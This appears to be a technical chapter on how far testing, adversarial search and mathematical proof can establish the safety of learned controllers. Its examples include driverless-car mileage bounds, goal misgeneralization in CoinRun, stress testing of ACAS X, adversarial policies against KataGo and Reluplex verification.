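Cars have a less demanding target than airliners, but it is still out of reach for a test fleet. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock used the zero-failure bound in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, to calculate that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

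Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate is 20% lower, then over 5 billion miles human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the driverless cars about 43. Chance could easily move the second figure by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. Half of all such tests would fail to detect the improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take 100 cars about 500 years. If the improvement were only 5%, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

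Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths and therefore need fewer miles.

| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
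| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

These figures are mainly an obstacle before release. A commercial fleet of 2,500 cars driving around the clock would cover 275 million miles in six months, but would need about 20 years to cover 11 billion. By then the human death rate used for comparison would be out of date, since it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating how well learned components perform in different situations, is also based on the premise that it is impractical to show by mileage alone that catastrophic events are rare.

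Two low failure rates are also hard to tell apart in tests of language models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a safety benchmark of 520 trials and two hypotheses about the model being tested. The first is that it produces harmful output once in 1,000 trials, and the second is that it does so once in 2,000. A test with no harmful output is only 1.3 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. An evaluator who thought the two equally likely before such a test should afterwards give the lower rate a probability of about 56%.

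### Shortening the test with other evidence

The main reply to these arguments is that assessors usually know something about the system before the test. They may have examined the design, checked parts of it mathematically or seen similar systems in use. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge without claiming more than they can justify.

Suppose that an assessor has confidence t that the controller is fault-free, so that its failure rate is exactly zero, and no opinion about how the remaining probability, 1 − t, is distributed. The assessor wants to claim that the rate is below b. The least favourable assumption is that if the controller has faults, its failure rate is exactly b, because any higher rate would be easier for the test to expose and any lower one would make the claim true. A fault-free controller passes n runs with certainty, and one with failure rate b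 passes them with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence after n clean runs is at least

t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − b)ⁿ)

If b is 1 in 10,000 and the required confidence is 95%, an assessor with t = 0.5 needs about 29,400 clean runs, almost the same as the 30,000 from the zero-failure bound. The number falls to about 7,500 with t = 0.9 and rises to about 51,400 with t = 0.1. With t = 0.95, the assessor needs no runs, because they already have the required confidence.

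Solving the formula for n shows how much a good prior can achieve:

n ≈ (1/b) · ln(19(1 − t)/t)

The prior affects only the logarithm, so the required testing time still scales with 1/b. For the aircraft system, b is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and an assessor with t = 0.9 would still need 7.5 billion failure-free hours, or about 850,000 years. Prior evidence can therefore replace most of the testing when the target is modest. At aviation rates, it is either far too weak to make testing practical or so strong that the test adds nothing, much as Littlewood and Strigini concluded.

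Prior confidence is more useful for a limited forecast, as in the staged deployment of cars. After n runs without a failure, the next n are at least 83% likely to be free of failures, even if t is only 0.5. This holds for any n, because a failure rate high enough to make a failure likely in the next n runs would probably have caused one in the last n. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case forecasts of this type. Operators often need a forecast only for a limited period, such as a fleet's next year.

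### Software that may be perfect

The quantity t needs justification, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful development and mathematical checking are evidence for it. These practices aim to remove faults altogether, so they bear on the probability that the program has no faults, called its probability of perfection. They provide little basis for saying that a faulty program fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

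Littlewood and John Rushby used this idea to avoid the problem with voting programs. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains their argument for a system with two channels. Channel A does the normal work and is too complex to be perfect. Channel B is very simple and only has to bring the system into a safe state if A fails dangerously. The probability that both channels fail on a random demand is at most p_A × p_B, where p_A is the probability that A fails on a random demand and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect.

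Multiplying is valid here, although it was not for the voting programs, because whether B is perfect doesn't depend on how hard a demand is. The calculation also rests on the cautious assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

The assessor's doubts about the two channels may still be connected, for instance because both teams could have misunderstood the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for such common causes, which gives a total of

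C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates of p_A and p_B. With C at 10⁻⁵ and both estimates at 10⁻³, the result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Two claims that are each within reach of ordinary evidence have produced a much stronger one. Common causes account for about nine tenths of the remaining risk, however, so further work on either channel would achieve little.

### Can anyone justify such a prior for a network?

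In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) contrast a reactor protection system, which may be simple enough to be fault-free, with driverless-car software, which "cannot be expected to be fault-free" because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. If t is zero, the formula above gives zero confidence no matter how many runs succeed.

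*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) replaces perfection with a less ambitious goal, a death rate of at most a hundredth of the human rate, and assumes the assessor has some prior confidence that the car meets it. The formula for n barely changes, with 1/b becoming 1/(b − ε), where ε is the goal. To show with 95% confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with 10% needs 476 million. As the claimed death rate falls towards the goal, the required distance grows without limit, and no distance supports a claim stricter than the goal.

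The 90% figure was an illustration, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from parts of the car that use no machine learning. A backup system that only has to bring the car to a safe stop may be simple enough to verify by conventional methods. The resulting prior would apply to the whole car and provide little evidence about the network.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) looks for evidence about the network itself. It divides the network's error on new inputs into several parts and tries to link each stage of development to a reduction in one of them. Robustness verification, which checks whether small changes to an input can change the output, could then provide a first bound on the error. This is a reasonable starting point for modest claims, but a bound on errors for single inputs falls far short of establishing 90%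 confidence in less than one death per 9 billion miles, especially since a car's errors in traffic affect its later inputs.

When the assessor starts with a strong prior, a failure also adds more to the testing required. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the car meets the goal, and wants to show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death has occurred. A standard calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion. The conservative method requires more because the assessor has not ruled out that a car meeting the goal would cause only one death in 10¹⁵ miles. If so, the death is strong evidence that this car does not meet the goal.

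### When the tests may be correlated

All of these calculations assume independent runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, relaxed this assumption by adding to the model the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If this probability is 1, the controller either passes every test in a series or fails them all. A controller with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether the series contains ten tests or ten million. Something similar can happen in practice if all the test cases are easy, or if the checking program overlooks failures.

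This explains why worst-case confidence can eventually fall as clean runs accumulate, as it did for the driverless-car monitor. Even a good controller with a small failure rate is unlikely to survive an extremely long series of independent tests, while a worse one whose results are perfectly correlated survives it easily. A fault-free controller would also survive, so Salako and Zhao found that confidence does not collapse if the assessor has grounds to think that the system may be perfect. Instead it levels off at

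t / (t + (1 − b)φ)

where φ is the prior probability that the results are positively correlated. With t = 0.7 and φ = 0.05, the ceiling is about 93%, so no amount of testing will give 95% confidence. Reducing φ to 0.01 raises the ceiling to nearly 99%.

For a system that cannot be perfect, even a very small doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly weaken what testing shows. In one example, after 100,000 tests without a failure, an assessor who is certain that the results are independent can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 21,000. An assessor who allows a 0.35% chance that the results are positively correlated can be 99% confident only that the rate is below 1 in 10.

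Oddly, a few failures can help build confidence. Seeing both passes and failures rules out a controller whose runs must all pass or all fail, so later clean runs count as evidence again. In Salako and Zhao's driving example, worst-case confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver can approach certainty only if some failures have occurred, although each failure greatly increases the miles required. Assessors can also reduce their doubts without waiting for a fatal crash, for instance by feeding known failures to the checking program to see whether it catches them.

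## The case for choosing tests that can prove the controller wrong

Driving a car around an empty car park ten thousand times provides almost no evidence that it will brake for pedestrians, because a car that never does would also complete every lap. Many engineers therefore care less about how many tests a controller has passed than about how likely each test was to expose a fault.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her account of scientific evidence on a similar idea. She calls a test severe if the claim being tested would probably have failed had it been false. Passing a test supports the claim only to the extent that the test was severe.

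### The likelihood ratio of a test

Suppose that a tester wants to know whether a controller follows the intended rule or one particular faulty rule. The likelihood ratio of a pass is

L = P(pass | intended rule) / P(pass | faulty rule)

By Bayes' theorem, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the intended rule by L. If L is 1, the odds do not change, however impressive the performance looked. A decisive test has a large L, which means the faulty controller would probably fail it. Unlike this calculation, Mayo's approach does not assign probabilities to hypotheses, but under either, a pass is not evidence for the intended rule if a faulty controller would pass too.

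By this measure, an ordinary random run is a very weak test. If a faulty controller fails once in 10,000 runs and a sound one never fails, each clean run has a likelihood ratio of 1.0001 in favor of the sound controller. The ratios of independent tests multiply, so 30,000 clean runs give a ratio of about 20. Passing a single test that the faulty controller would fail nine times out of ten gives a ratio of 10, which is as much evidence as about 23,000 clean random runs.

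### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other hazards to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play it on many different computer-generated levels. The networks earned reward only by collecting the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall.

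Such a network might have learned to seek the coin or simply to go right. The two rules produce the same behaviour on every ordinary level, so each success has a likelihood ratio of 1. A tester who starts with even odds between them will still have even odds after 10,000 successes.

Now suppose the tester moves the coin away from the direct route. Say a coin-seeking network would collect it with probability 0.98, and a network that goes right would bump into it with probability 0.10. One success then has a likelihood ratio of 9.8 and raises the probability that the network seeks the coin from 50% to about 91%. One failure has a ratio of 0.02/0.90 and lowers that probability from 50% to about 2%.

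When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the networks generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, dodging the hazards as skilfully as before. The researchers called this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which a network keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough to produce a network that could find them anywhere.

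Where the tester puts the coin matters a good deal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, placed coins at random in 50,000 levels, and a network that had learned to go right still collected 59.13% of them, because many lay on its way. A crude program that only ran or jumped to the right collected 55.50%. If a coin-seeking network succeeds 98% of the time, it is less than 1.7 times as likely to collect a randomly placed coin as the network that goes right, and it takes five successes in a row to provide as much evidence as one success with a well-placed coin.

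Even 98% is generous, since another network that Armstrong and colleagues trained, which does go back for coins, collected only 71.70% of them. A success on a random level is therefore only 1.2 times as likely from that network as from the first. Watching the runs settled the question much faster than counting coins, because the first network kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

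The main weakness of this method is that it compares only the rules the tester has thought of. "Go to the wall" also fitted the training levels, so Langosco and colleagues built levels whose end wall the character could pass through. The network reached that wall 114 times and kept going right every time. A network that passed the moved-coin test could still be heading for anything yellow. This is plausible because, in another of their experiments, networks trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem when the only line was red.

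### Searching for failures automatically

Nobody can list every faulty rule that a large network might have learned. Falsification doesn't require such a list, because it searches automatically for any case in which the controller breaks its specification. One such search found a starting state from which Cyranka and colleagues' cart failed.

The search needs a sense of direction, which a plain verdict of pass or fail does not provide. Engineers therefore turn the specification into a robustness score, which measures how far a run stayed from breaking it. For the pendulum, whose angle θ must stay between 0 and 1 radian for half a second, the robustness score is

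ρ = the minimum, over that half second, of the smaller of θ and 1 − θ

A run in which the angle stays between 0.3 and 0.8 scores 0.2, and one that reaches 1.05 scores −0.05. A positive score means the run met the specification, and a negative score means the run violated it. Longer formulas are scored the same way, with "and" and "always" becoming minimums and "or" and "eventually" becoming maximums.

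An optimisation program then searches for a run that scores below zero. It simulates a run, changes the starting state or the disturbances slightly, and mostly keeps the changes that lower the score. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) mentions simulated annealing as one such method. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change that raises the score, which helps it leave a region where every small change raises the score but a failure lies further away.

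The number of cases can still be overwhelming. A control program that can take any of three paths at each step has about 3.5 billion possible histories over 20 steps. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) reduced the search by sorting histories into groups and calculating guaranteed limits on each group's robustness score. It discarded every group that could not fail and searched the rest. In tests on the control software for a water tank and a car engine, this sped up the search by up to 98.27%.

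An optimiser with too much freedom finds failures that nobody needs to fix. If it can make other drivers in the simulation do anything, it will make one swerve head-on into the car at the last moment, and no controller could avoid the crash. Testers can restrict the disturbances to plausible ones or weight the search towards likely failures.

### Likely failures of an aircraft collision-avoidance system

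Lee and colleagues took the second approach with ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or level off. Engineers wrote the rules for its predecessor, TCAS. ACAS X looks up a penalty for each possible manoeuvre in a large table and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. An optimisation program calculated the table from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave. ACAS X is not a neural network, but it poses a similar problem, because its rules were computed and testers have to discover what they do in unusual encounters.

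Adaptive stress testing treats the search for a failure as a game for a reinforcement learning program, which plays against the system under test. The state, s, covers everything in the simulation at a given moment, including the positions and speeds of the aircraft. The disturbance, x, is what the program chooses each second. In this case it consisted of the pilots' turns, climbs and changes of speed, except that a pilot who had received an instruction to climb or descend always obeyed it after a delay of three or five seconds. The program received the following rewards:

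- a fixed bonus if the run ended in a near mid-air collision, meaning that two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally
- −d if it ended without one, where d was the distance between the aircraft at their closest
- log p(x | s) at every step before the end, where p is the probability that real pilots would behave that way

The second reward guides the program towards closer encounters before it has found any failure. The third favours plausible failures. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so when the program achieves the highest total reward, it has found the most likely route to a near-collision.

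Monte Carlo tree search, the method used to maximise this reward, builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences. Each simulation follows the branches with the best average reward so far, with a bonus for rarely tried ones, and then completes the run with random disturbances. The reward from that run updates the averages along the branches it followed.

Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read or set. They therefore let the search choose the seed of the simulator's random-number generator at each step. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search could return to any earlier moment by replaying them. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) adds that using seeds avoided the complication of explicitly controlling all the simulator's models of sensors, aircraft and pilots.

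The search ran up to 2,000 simulations from each of 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18 of the encounters. With three aircraft, it found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Ordinary random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

Several of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. ACAS X told one pilot to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below. Other failures required a pilot to fly hard in the wrong direction before obeying, which Lee and colleagues considered very unlikely in practice. The most useful discovery was a failure involving three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then held the same vertical speed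 and converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

The 18% is the share of starting positions, drawn from situations likely to end in a near-collision, from which an intensive search could find a near-collision. It is not a failure rate, and measuring that rate still required ordinary simulation. In one set of 75 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near-collision was 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS.

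Lee and colleagues also ran the two systems side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 runs in which only ACAS X, the newer system, had a near-collision and 39 in which only TCAS did. ACAS X was safer overall, but it had weaknesses that TCAS lacked. For instance, it tends to warn later, which reduces needless alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

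### Opponents trained to cause failures

An adversary can also be a neural network that improves over thousands of attempts. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, used one to compare two networks that follow another car on a motorway, two seconds behind it. One network had learned by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Neither crashed in ten simulated hours of hand-designed tests, and the imitation network looked safer because it always stayed at least 1.7 seconds behind the car ahead, while the other came within 1.1 seconds.

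Kuutti and colleagues then trained a network to drive the leading car and rewarded it for shortening the gap. They limited its speed, braking and acceleration to keep its driving plausible. Over 50,000 episodes each, the imitation network crashed 11,227 times and the reinforcement learning network 16 times. The adversary exposed a fault in the imitation network, which accelerated to close any gap longer than two seconds, even if the car ahead was already braking hard.

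These counts don't measure crash rates in normal traffic either, since few drivers try to make the car behind hit them. But the ten-hour test had ranked the two controllers in the wrong order for sudden braking, and ten more hours of the same kind of testing would probably have given the same ranking.

The best-known adversary of this kind plays the board game Go. KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, had learned from an enormous number of games against itself and was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a network to play only against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary could see which moves KataGo's network favoured in any position, but could not read the network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

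Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked the Go program KataGo into ending the game too early, but this worked only when KataGo used almost no search. They added a rule to prevent this and trained a second adversary, which drew KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The same adversary loses to human amateurs. Human experts have learned the trick and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

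KataGo's games against itself had therefore been weak tests for this fault. An opponent with the same fault is unlikely to create the positions that would reveal it, so many more of those games would not have helped much.

A fault can be hard to fix even after somebody has found it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

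| Defence | Against earlier adversaries | Against a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost up to 92% of games |
| Nine rounds of alternately training an adversary and a defender | Lost a low single-digit percentage of games | Lost 81% of games |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | Lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary | Lost 78% of games |

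These results come from different strength settings, so the rows are not directly comparable. More search by the defender sometimes helped a great deal. One adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512. But another adversary still won 42% of games against the same defender when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and human players find these variations about equally easy to counter.

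The defences made attacks take more compute, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. Their results also show that a test can become uninformative once the controller has trained on it. Before the repair, a win against the original adversary would have been strong evidence that KataGo had no such weakness. After KataGo had trained on those positions, a version still vulnerable to a slightly different ring would beat that adversary as reliably as a version without the weakness, so the likelihood ratio of a win had fallen to about 1.

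### Keeping track of what the tests have covered

A search that rewards failures tends to keep finding the same kinds of failure. Coverage-driven verification deals with this by recording which situations the tests have reached. Chip designers made it their standard method, and developers of driverless cars now use it widely.

The team lists the features that could affect the controller, such as road type, weather, the speed of the car ahead and the presence of a cyclist, and divides each into a few ranges. A program generates random tests within limits the team sets, and automatic checkers compare every run with the specification. Another program records which ranges and combinations the tests have reached. The team then adjusts the generator to cover those the tests missed.

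Testing every combination of feature ranges is usually impossible. Ten features with five ranges each have almost 9.8 million combinations, but only 1,125 pairs of ranges from different features. Each test covers 45 of these pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all. These tests would catch a fault that always appears when a cyclist is present in heavy rain, but they could miss one that also requires low sun.

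For handwritten software, engineers can also measure which lines of code the tests have run. This measure is of little use for a typical neural network, which performs the same multiplications whatever the input, so a single run executes all of its code. Engineers therefore have to measure a learned controller's test coverage mainly by which situations the tests include.

The method can only test the features on its list. A delivery robot once blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a road crossing by standing still. Its developers could have tested every combination of speed, weather and pavement width and still missed the problem if nobody had thought that a stationary robot could be dangerous. A falling rate of new failures may mean that few faults are left, or that the generator keeps producing the kinds of test that the controller already passes.

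### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Searches and coverage records help developers to find faults, but a decision about whether to deploy a controller usually also needs a failure rate. In n random runs with failure probability p, a tester should expect about np failures, give or take √(np). The relative error is therefore about

1/√(np)

Reducing it to 10% takes 100 failures. If p is 10⁻⁶, this means 10⁸ runs.

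Importance sampling can reduce this number enormously. The tester deliberately generates dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality and then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If f(x) is the probability of scenario x in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if the controller fails in the i-th run and 0 if it does not.

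Suppose that another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and that the controller crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is then one in a million trips. A tester who makes a car cut in on half of all simulated trips will see about 100 crashes in 20,000 runs. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or 10⁻⁶, which matches the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need 5,000 times as many runs to reach the same relative error of about 10%.

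The difficult part, as Katz and colleagues point out, is choosing q. They describe the cross-entropy method, which adjusts it over several rounds. The tester runs a batch of scenarios, looks at those that came closest to failure, shifts q towards them and repeats. (Other researchers try to estimate rare failures from a network's internal workings instead of from runs alone.)

The estimate is correct on average only if q gives some probability to every scenario in which the controller can fail. Suppose debris falls onto the road on one trip in 100,000 and the controller crashes in 40% of those cases. Debris then causes four crashes per million trips. If other causes add one more, the true crash rate is five in a million, but if the generator never produces debris, the estimate will settle at one in a million. More runs will shrink the margin of error around the wrong number, and nothing in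 the results will reveal the mistake.

Including debris extremely rarely is hardly better. If it appears in one simulated run in 10 million, a test of 20,000 runs will almost certainly miss it. If it does appear and causes a crash, that crash has a weight of 100 and raises the estimated crash rate to about 0.5%, a thousand times the true rate.

### Dangerous traffic in simulation

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Shuo Feng and colleagues described how to apply this method to driverless cars. A reinforcement learning program decides when the surrounding vehicles should behave dangerously. Most moments on the road involve no danger, and the program learns almost nothing from them, so Feng and colleagues removed them from the training data and joined the critical moments together. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) report in *TeraSim* that the technique makes estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times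 faster.

The traffic simulator TeraSim uses this technique. It first reproduces ordinary traffic from recorded driving, then adds hazards such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a cyclist swerving or a car failing to give way. Each hazard has a condition that triggers it, a behaviour that follows and a probability based on real crash data. For example, a rear-end hazard might become possible when a vehicle comes within 20 metres of another moving at least 5 metres per second slower.

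Sun and colleagues used it to test the planning component of Autoware, a free software package for driverless cars. They gave the planner perfect information about the traffic lights and everything around it, so that perception errors could not affect the results. They ran about 6,000 test episodes, which took 936 hours, and estimated a rate of 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles. Their figure for human drivers is 1.86 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, or one every 540,000 miles.

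At that rate, plain simulation of Autoware's planner would produce 100 crashes in about 24,000 miles, so a special method was hardly needed. A faster method helps much more when the controller is as good as a human driver. Plain simulation would then take 54 million miles to produce 100 crashes, while a method 1,000 times faster would take 54,000 miles.

TeraSim also produced accidents whose full sequence nobody had scripted. In one, a car cut in front of the Autoware vehicle, which braked to a stop and then moved off so slowly that the car behind ran into it. Sun and colleagues accept that the Autoware vehicle was not mainly to blame but argue that a quicker recovery might have prevented the crash. Ordinary simulation would rarely produce two such mistakes in a row.

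Each part of that accident was still on the list of hazards. The simulator can combine listed hazards in new ways, but its crash rate excludes accidents that no combination of them can produce. The rate also depends on how closely the simulated traffic matches real traffic.

### What a failed search shows

A failure found by a search is a clear result that anyone can check by rerunning the case, but a search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. When Lee and colleagues' search ended without a near-collision, they could not tell whether none was possible from that starting position or whether the search had missed one.

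The likelihood ratio makes the problem precise. If a search would find a certain kind of fault with probability s when the fault is present, an empty search has a ratio of

1/(1 − s)

in favour of the fault's absence. With s = 0.9, it raises even odds to 91%. With s = 0.1, it raises them only to 53%. If nobody knows s, an empty search has no definite value as evidence, however much computing time it took.

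Two of the experiments above show how easily a search can miss a real fault. In one of the speed ranges that Kuutti and colleagues tried, the adversary first caused a crash with the reinforcement learning network after an average of 2,451 episodes. Each training run lasted 2,500 episodes, so a slightly shorter run would probably have found nothing. During the nine rounds of training in Go, three of the defended versions seemed much harder to beat than the others. But the last adversary beat every version, even when the defender used a lot of search, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck.

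Testers can estimate s by planting faults. They might leave one kind of situation out of a network's training, confirm that the network now fails there, and see whether the search finds the fault without help. If it finds 18 out of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of s is 90%. But because 20 is a small sample, s could be as low as 72% at 95% confidence. At that value, a search that finds nothing would raise 50% confidence in the controller only to 78%.

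Repeating the search helps if the new attempt can fail for different reasons. Kuutti and colleagues found that each training run of their adversary tended to settle on one way of causing crashes, which differed between runs, so several fresh starts are probably better than one long search. Restarting does not help if every attempt relies on the same incomplete list of disturbances.

The planted faults also need to resemble the unknown ones, which is difficult because testers can plant only faults they have thought of. Before 2022, a search could have found every weakness a tester was likely to plant in KataGo and still missed the rings.

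## The case for mathematical proof

A search that finds no failure may have missed one, but a proof can rule out failure for every input in a region. If an engineer proves that the pendulum's network pushes back against every lean between 0.1 and 1 radian, the result holds at every angle in that range, including those, such as 0.7312, that nobody would think to try.

Proof is also useful when the acceptable failure rate is so low that confirming it by testing would take too many trials. The effort a proof takes depends instead on the network, the region and the property. If the model of the plant is right, a valid proof rules out every failure in the region.

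Engineers already check some ordinary software this way. In model checking, as Manganaris and colleagues describe it, a program explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms that the model meets its specification or returns an execution that violates it. A network's inputs are real numbers, so a verifier can't check its executions one by one and has to reason about whole regions of inputs.

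### Networks made of linear pieces

Most networks that people have verified use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, as the pendulum's network does. A ReLU takes an input z and outputs max(0, z). It is off when it outputs zero and on when it passes z through. If we know which units are on, we can replace the whole network with a single linear formula.

The pendulum's network is small enough for a rough count of these formulas. Each of the 25 units in the first layer switches along a straight line in the plane of angle and speed, and 25 lines cut a plane into at most 326 pieces. The second layer can cut each of those into at most 326 smaller pieces, so the network consists of at most 106,276 linear formulas, one for each piece. Checking a formula over its piece is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly.

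With more inputs and more layers, the number of on-off patterns becomes unmanageable. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Most can't occur, but an exact verifier has to rule them out somehow.

*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the best-known exact verifier, includes a proof that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone who finds a violation can demonstrate it by running the network once, but no method of finding violations is likely to be fast on every network. The idea is to turn logic puzzles into networks. Let each input stand for true (1) or false (0). Then 1 − a means "not a", and

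1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 if at least one of a, b and c is true and 0 if none is. A network can add up many such clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if they all hold. For inputs between 0 and 1, the extra output a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero excludes everything in between. Asking whether the network can produce that total is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution, and puzzles of this kind are the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

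### Checking the ACAS Xu networks

The main test case for Reluplex was ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for drones. Its table of penalties takes up more than 2 gigabytes, so engineers trained 45 networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

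One property requires that the advice not be "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and coming closer. The formal version expresses these conditions as ranges, such as a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet. The verifier then searches those ranges for an encounter in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score and is therefore the advice given.

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear programming. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the approach to convolutional networks, explains that Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input. For example, a unit might have an input of −2 and an output of 3. The program then repairs one such pair at a time while keeping the linear equations satisfied. If a pair repeatedly needs repair, the program splits the problem into a case with the unit on and a case with the unit off. It stops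 when every pair matches, which gives a real violation of the property, or when every case is found to be impossible, which proves the property.

Reluplex is practical because it splits a unit into separate cases only when it can't resolve the unit otherwise. Splitting every unit would make the number of cases grow exponentially, according to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), a follow-up by the same group. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier exact methods could.

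Reluplex proved the property about oncoming aircraft for all 42 networks the team tried it on. Another property requires the network to advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" if the two aircraft have a large vertical separation and the previous advice was "weak left". After about 11 hours, Reluplex disproved this property by finding an input for which the network advised something else. The fault was probably more of a nuisance than a threat, because aircraft that are far apart vertically are in no immediate danger, but the input gave the team an exact case to study.

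### Bounds and branches

Most newer tools begin with bounds rather than exact cases. A very small network is enough to show how they work:

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

The network has one input, x, and two hidden units, and its output, u, is always −x. Suppose we want to prove that x + u stays between −0.1 and 0.1 whenever x is between −1 and 1. The true value of x + u is always zero.

Plain interval arithmetic replaces each quantity with its range. Both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 1], so u lies in [−1, 1] and x + u in [−2, 2]. This bound is correct but useless, because the calculation does not account for how u depends on x.

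Linear bound propagation keeps some of that connection by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1,

x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ x/2 + 1/2

and the same holds for ReLU(−x) with −x in place of x. Subtracting one pair of bounds from the other gives

−x − 1/2 ≤ u ≤ −x + 1/2

so x + u lies in [−1/2, 1/2]. This is four times tighter, though still too loose for the property.

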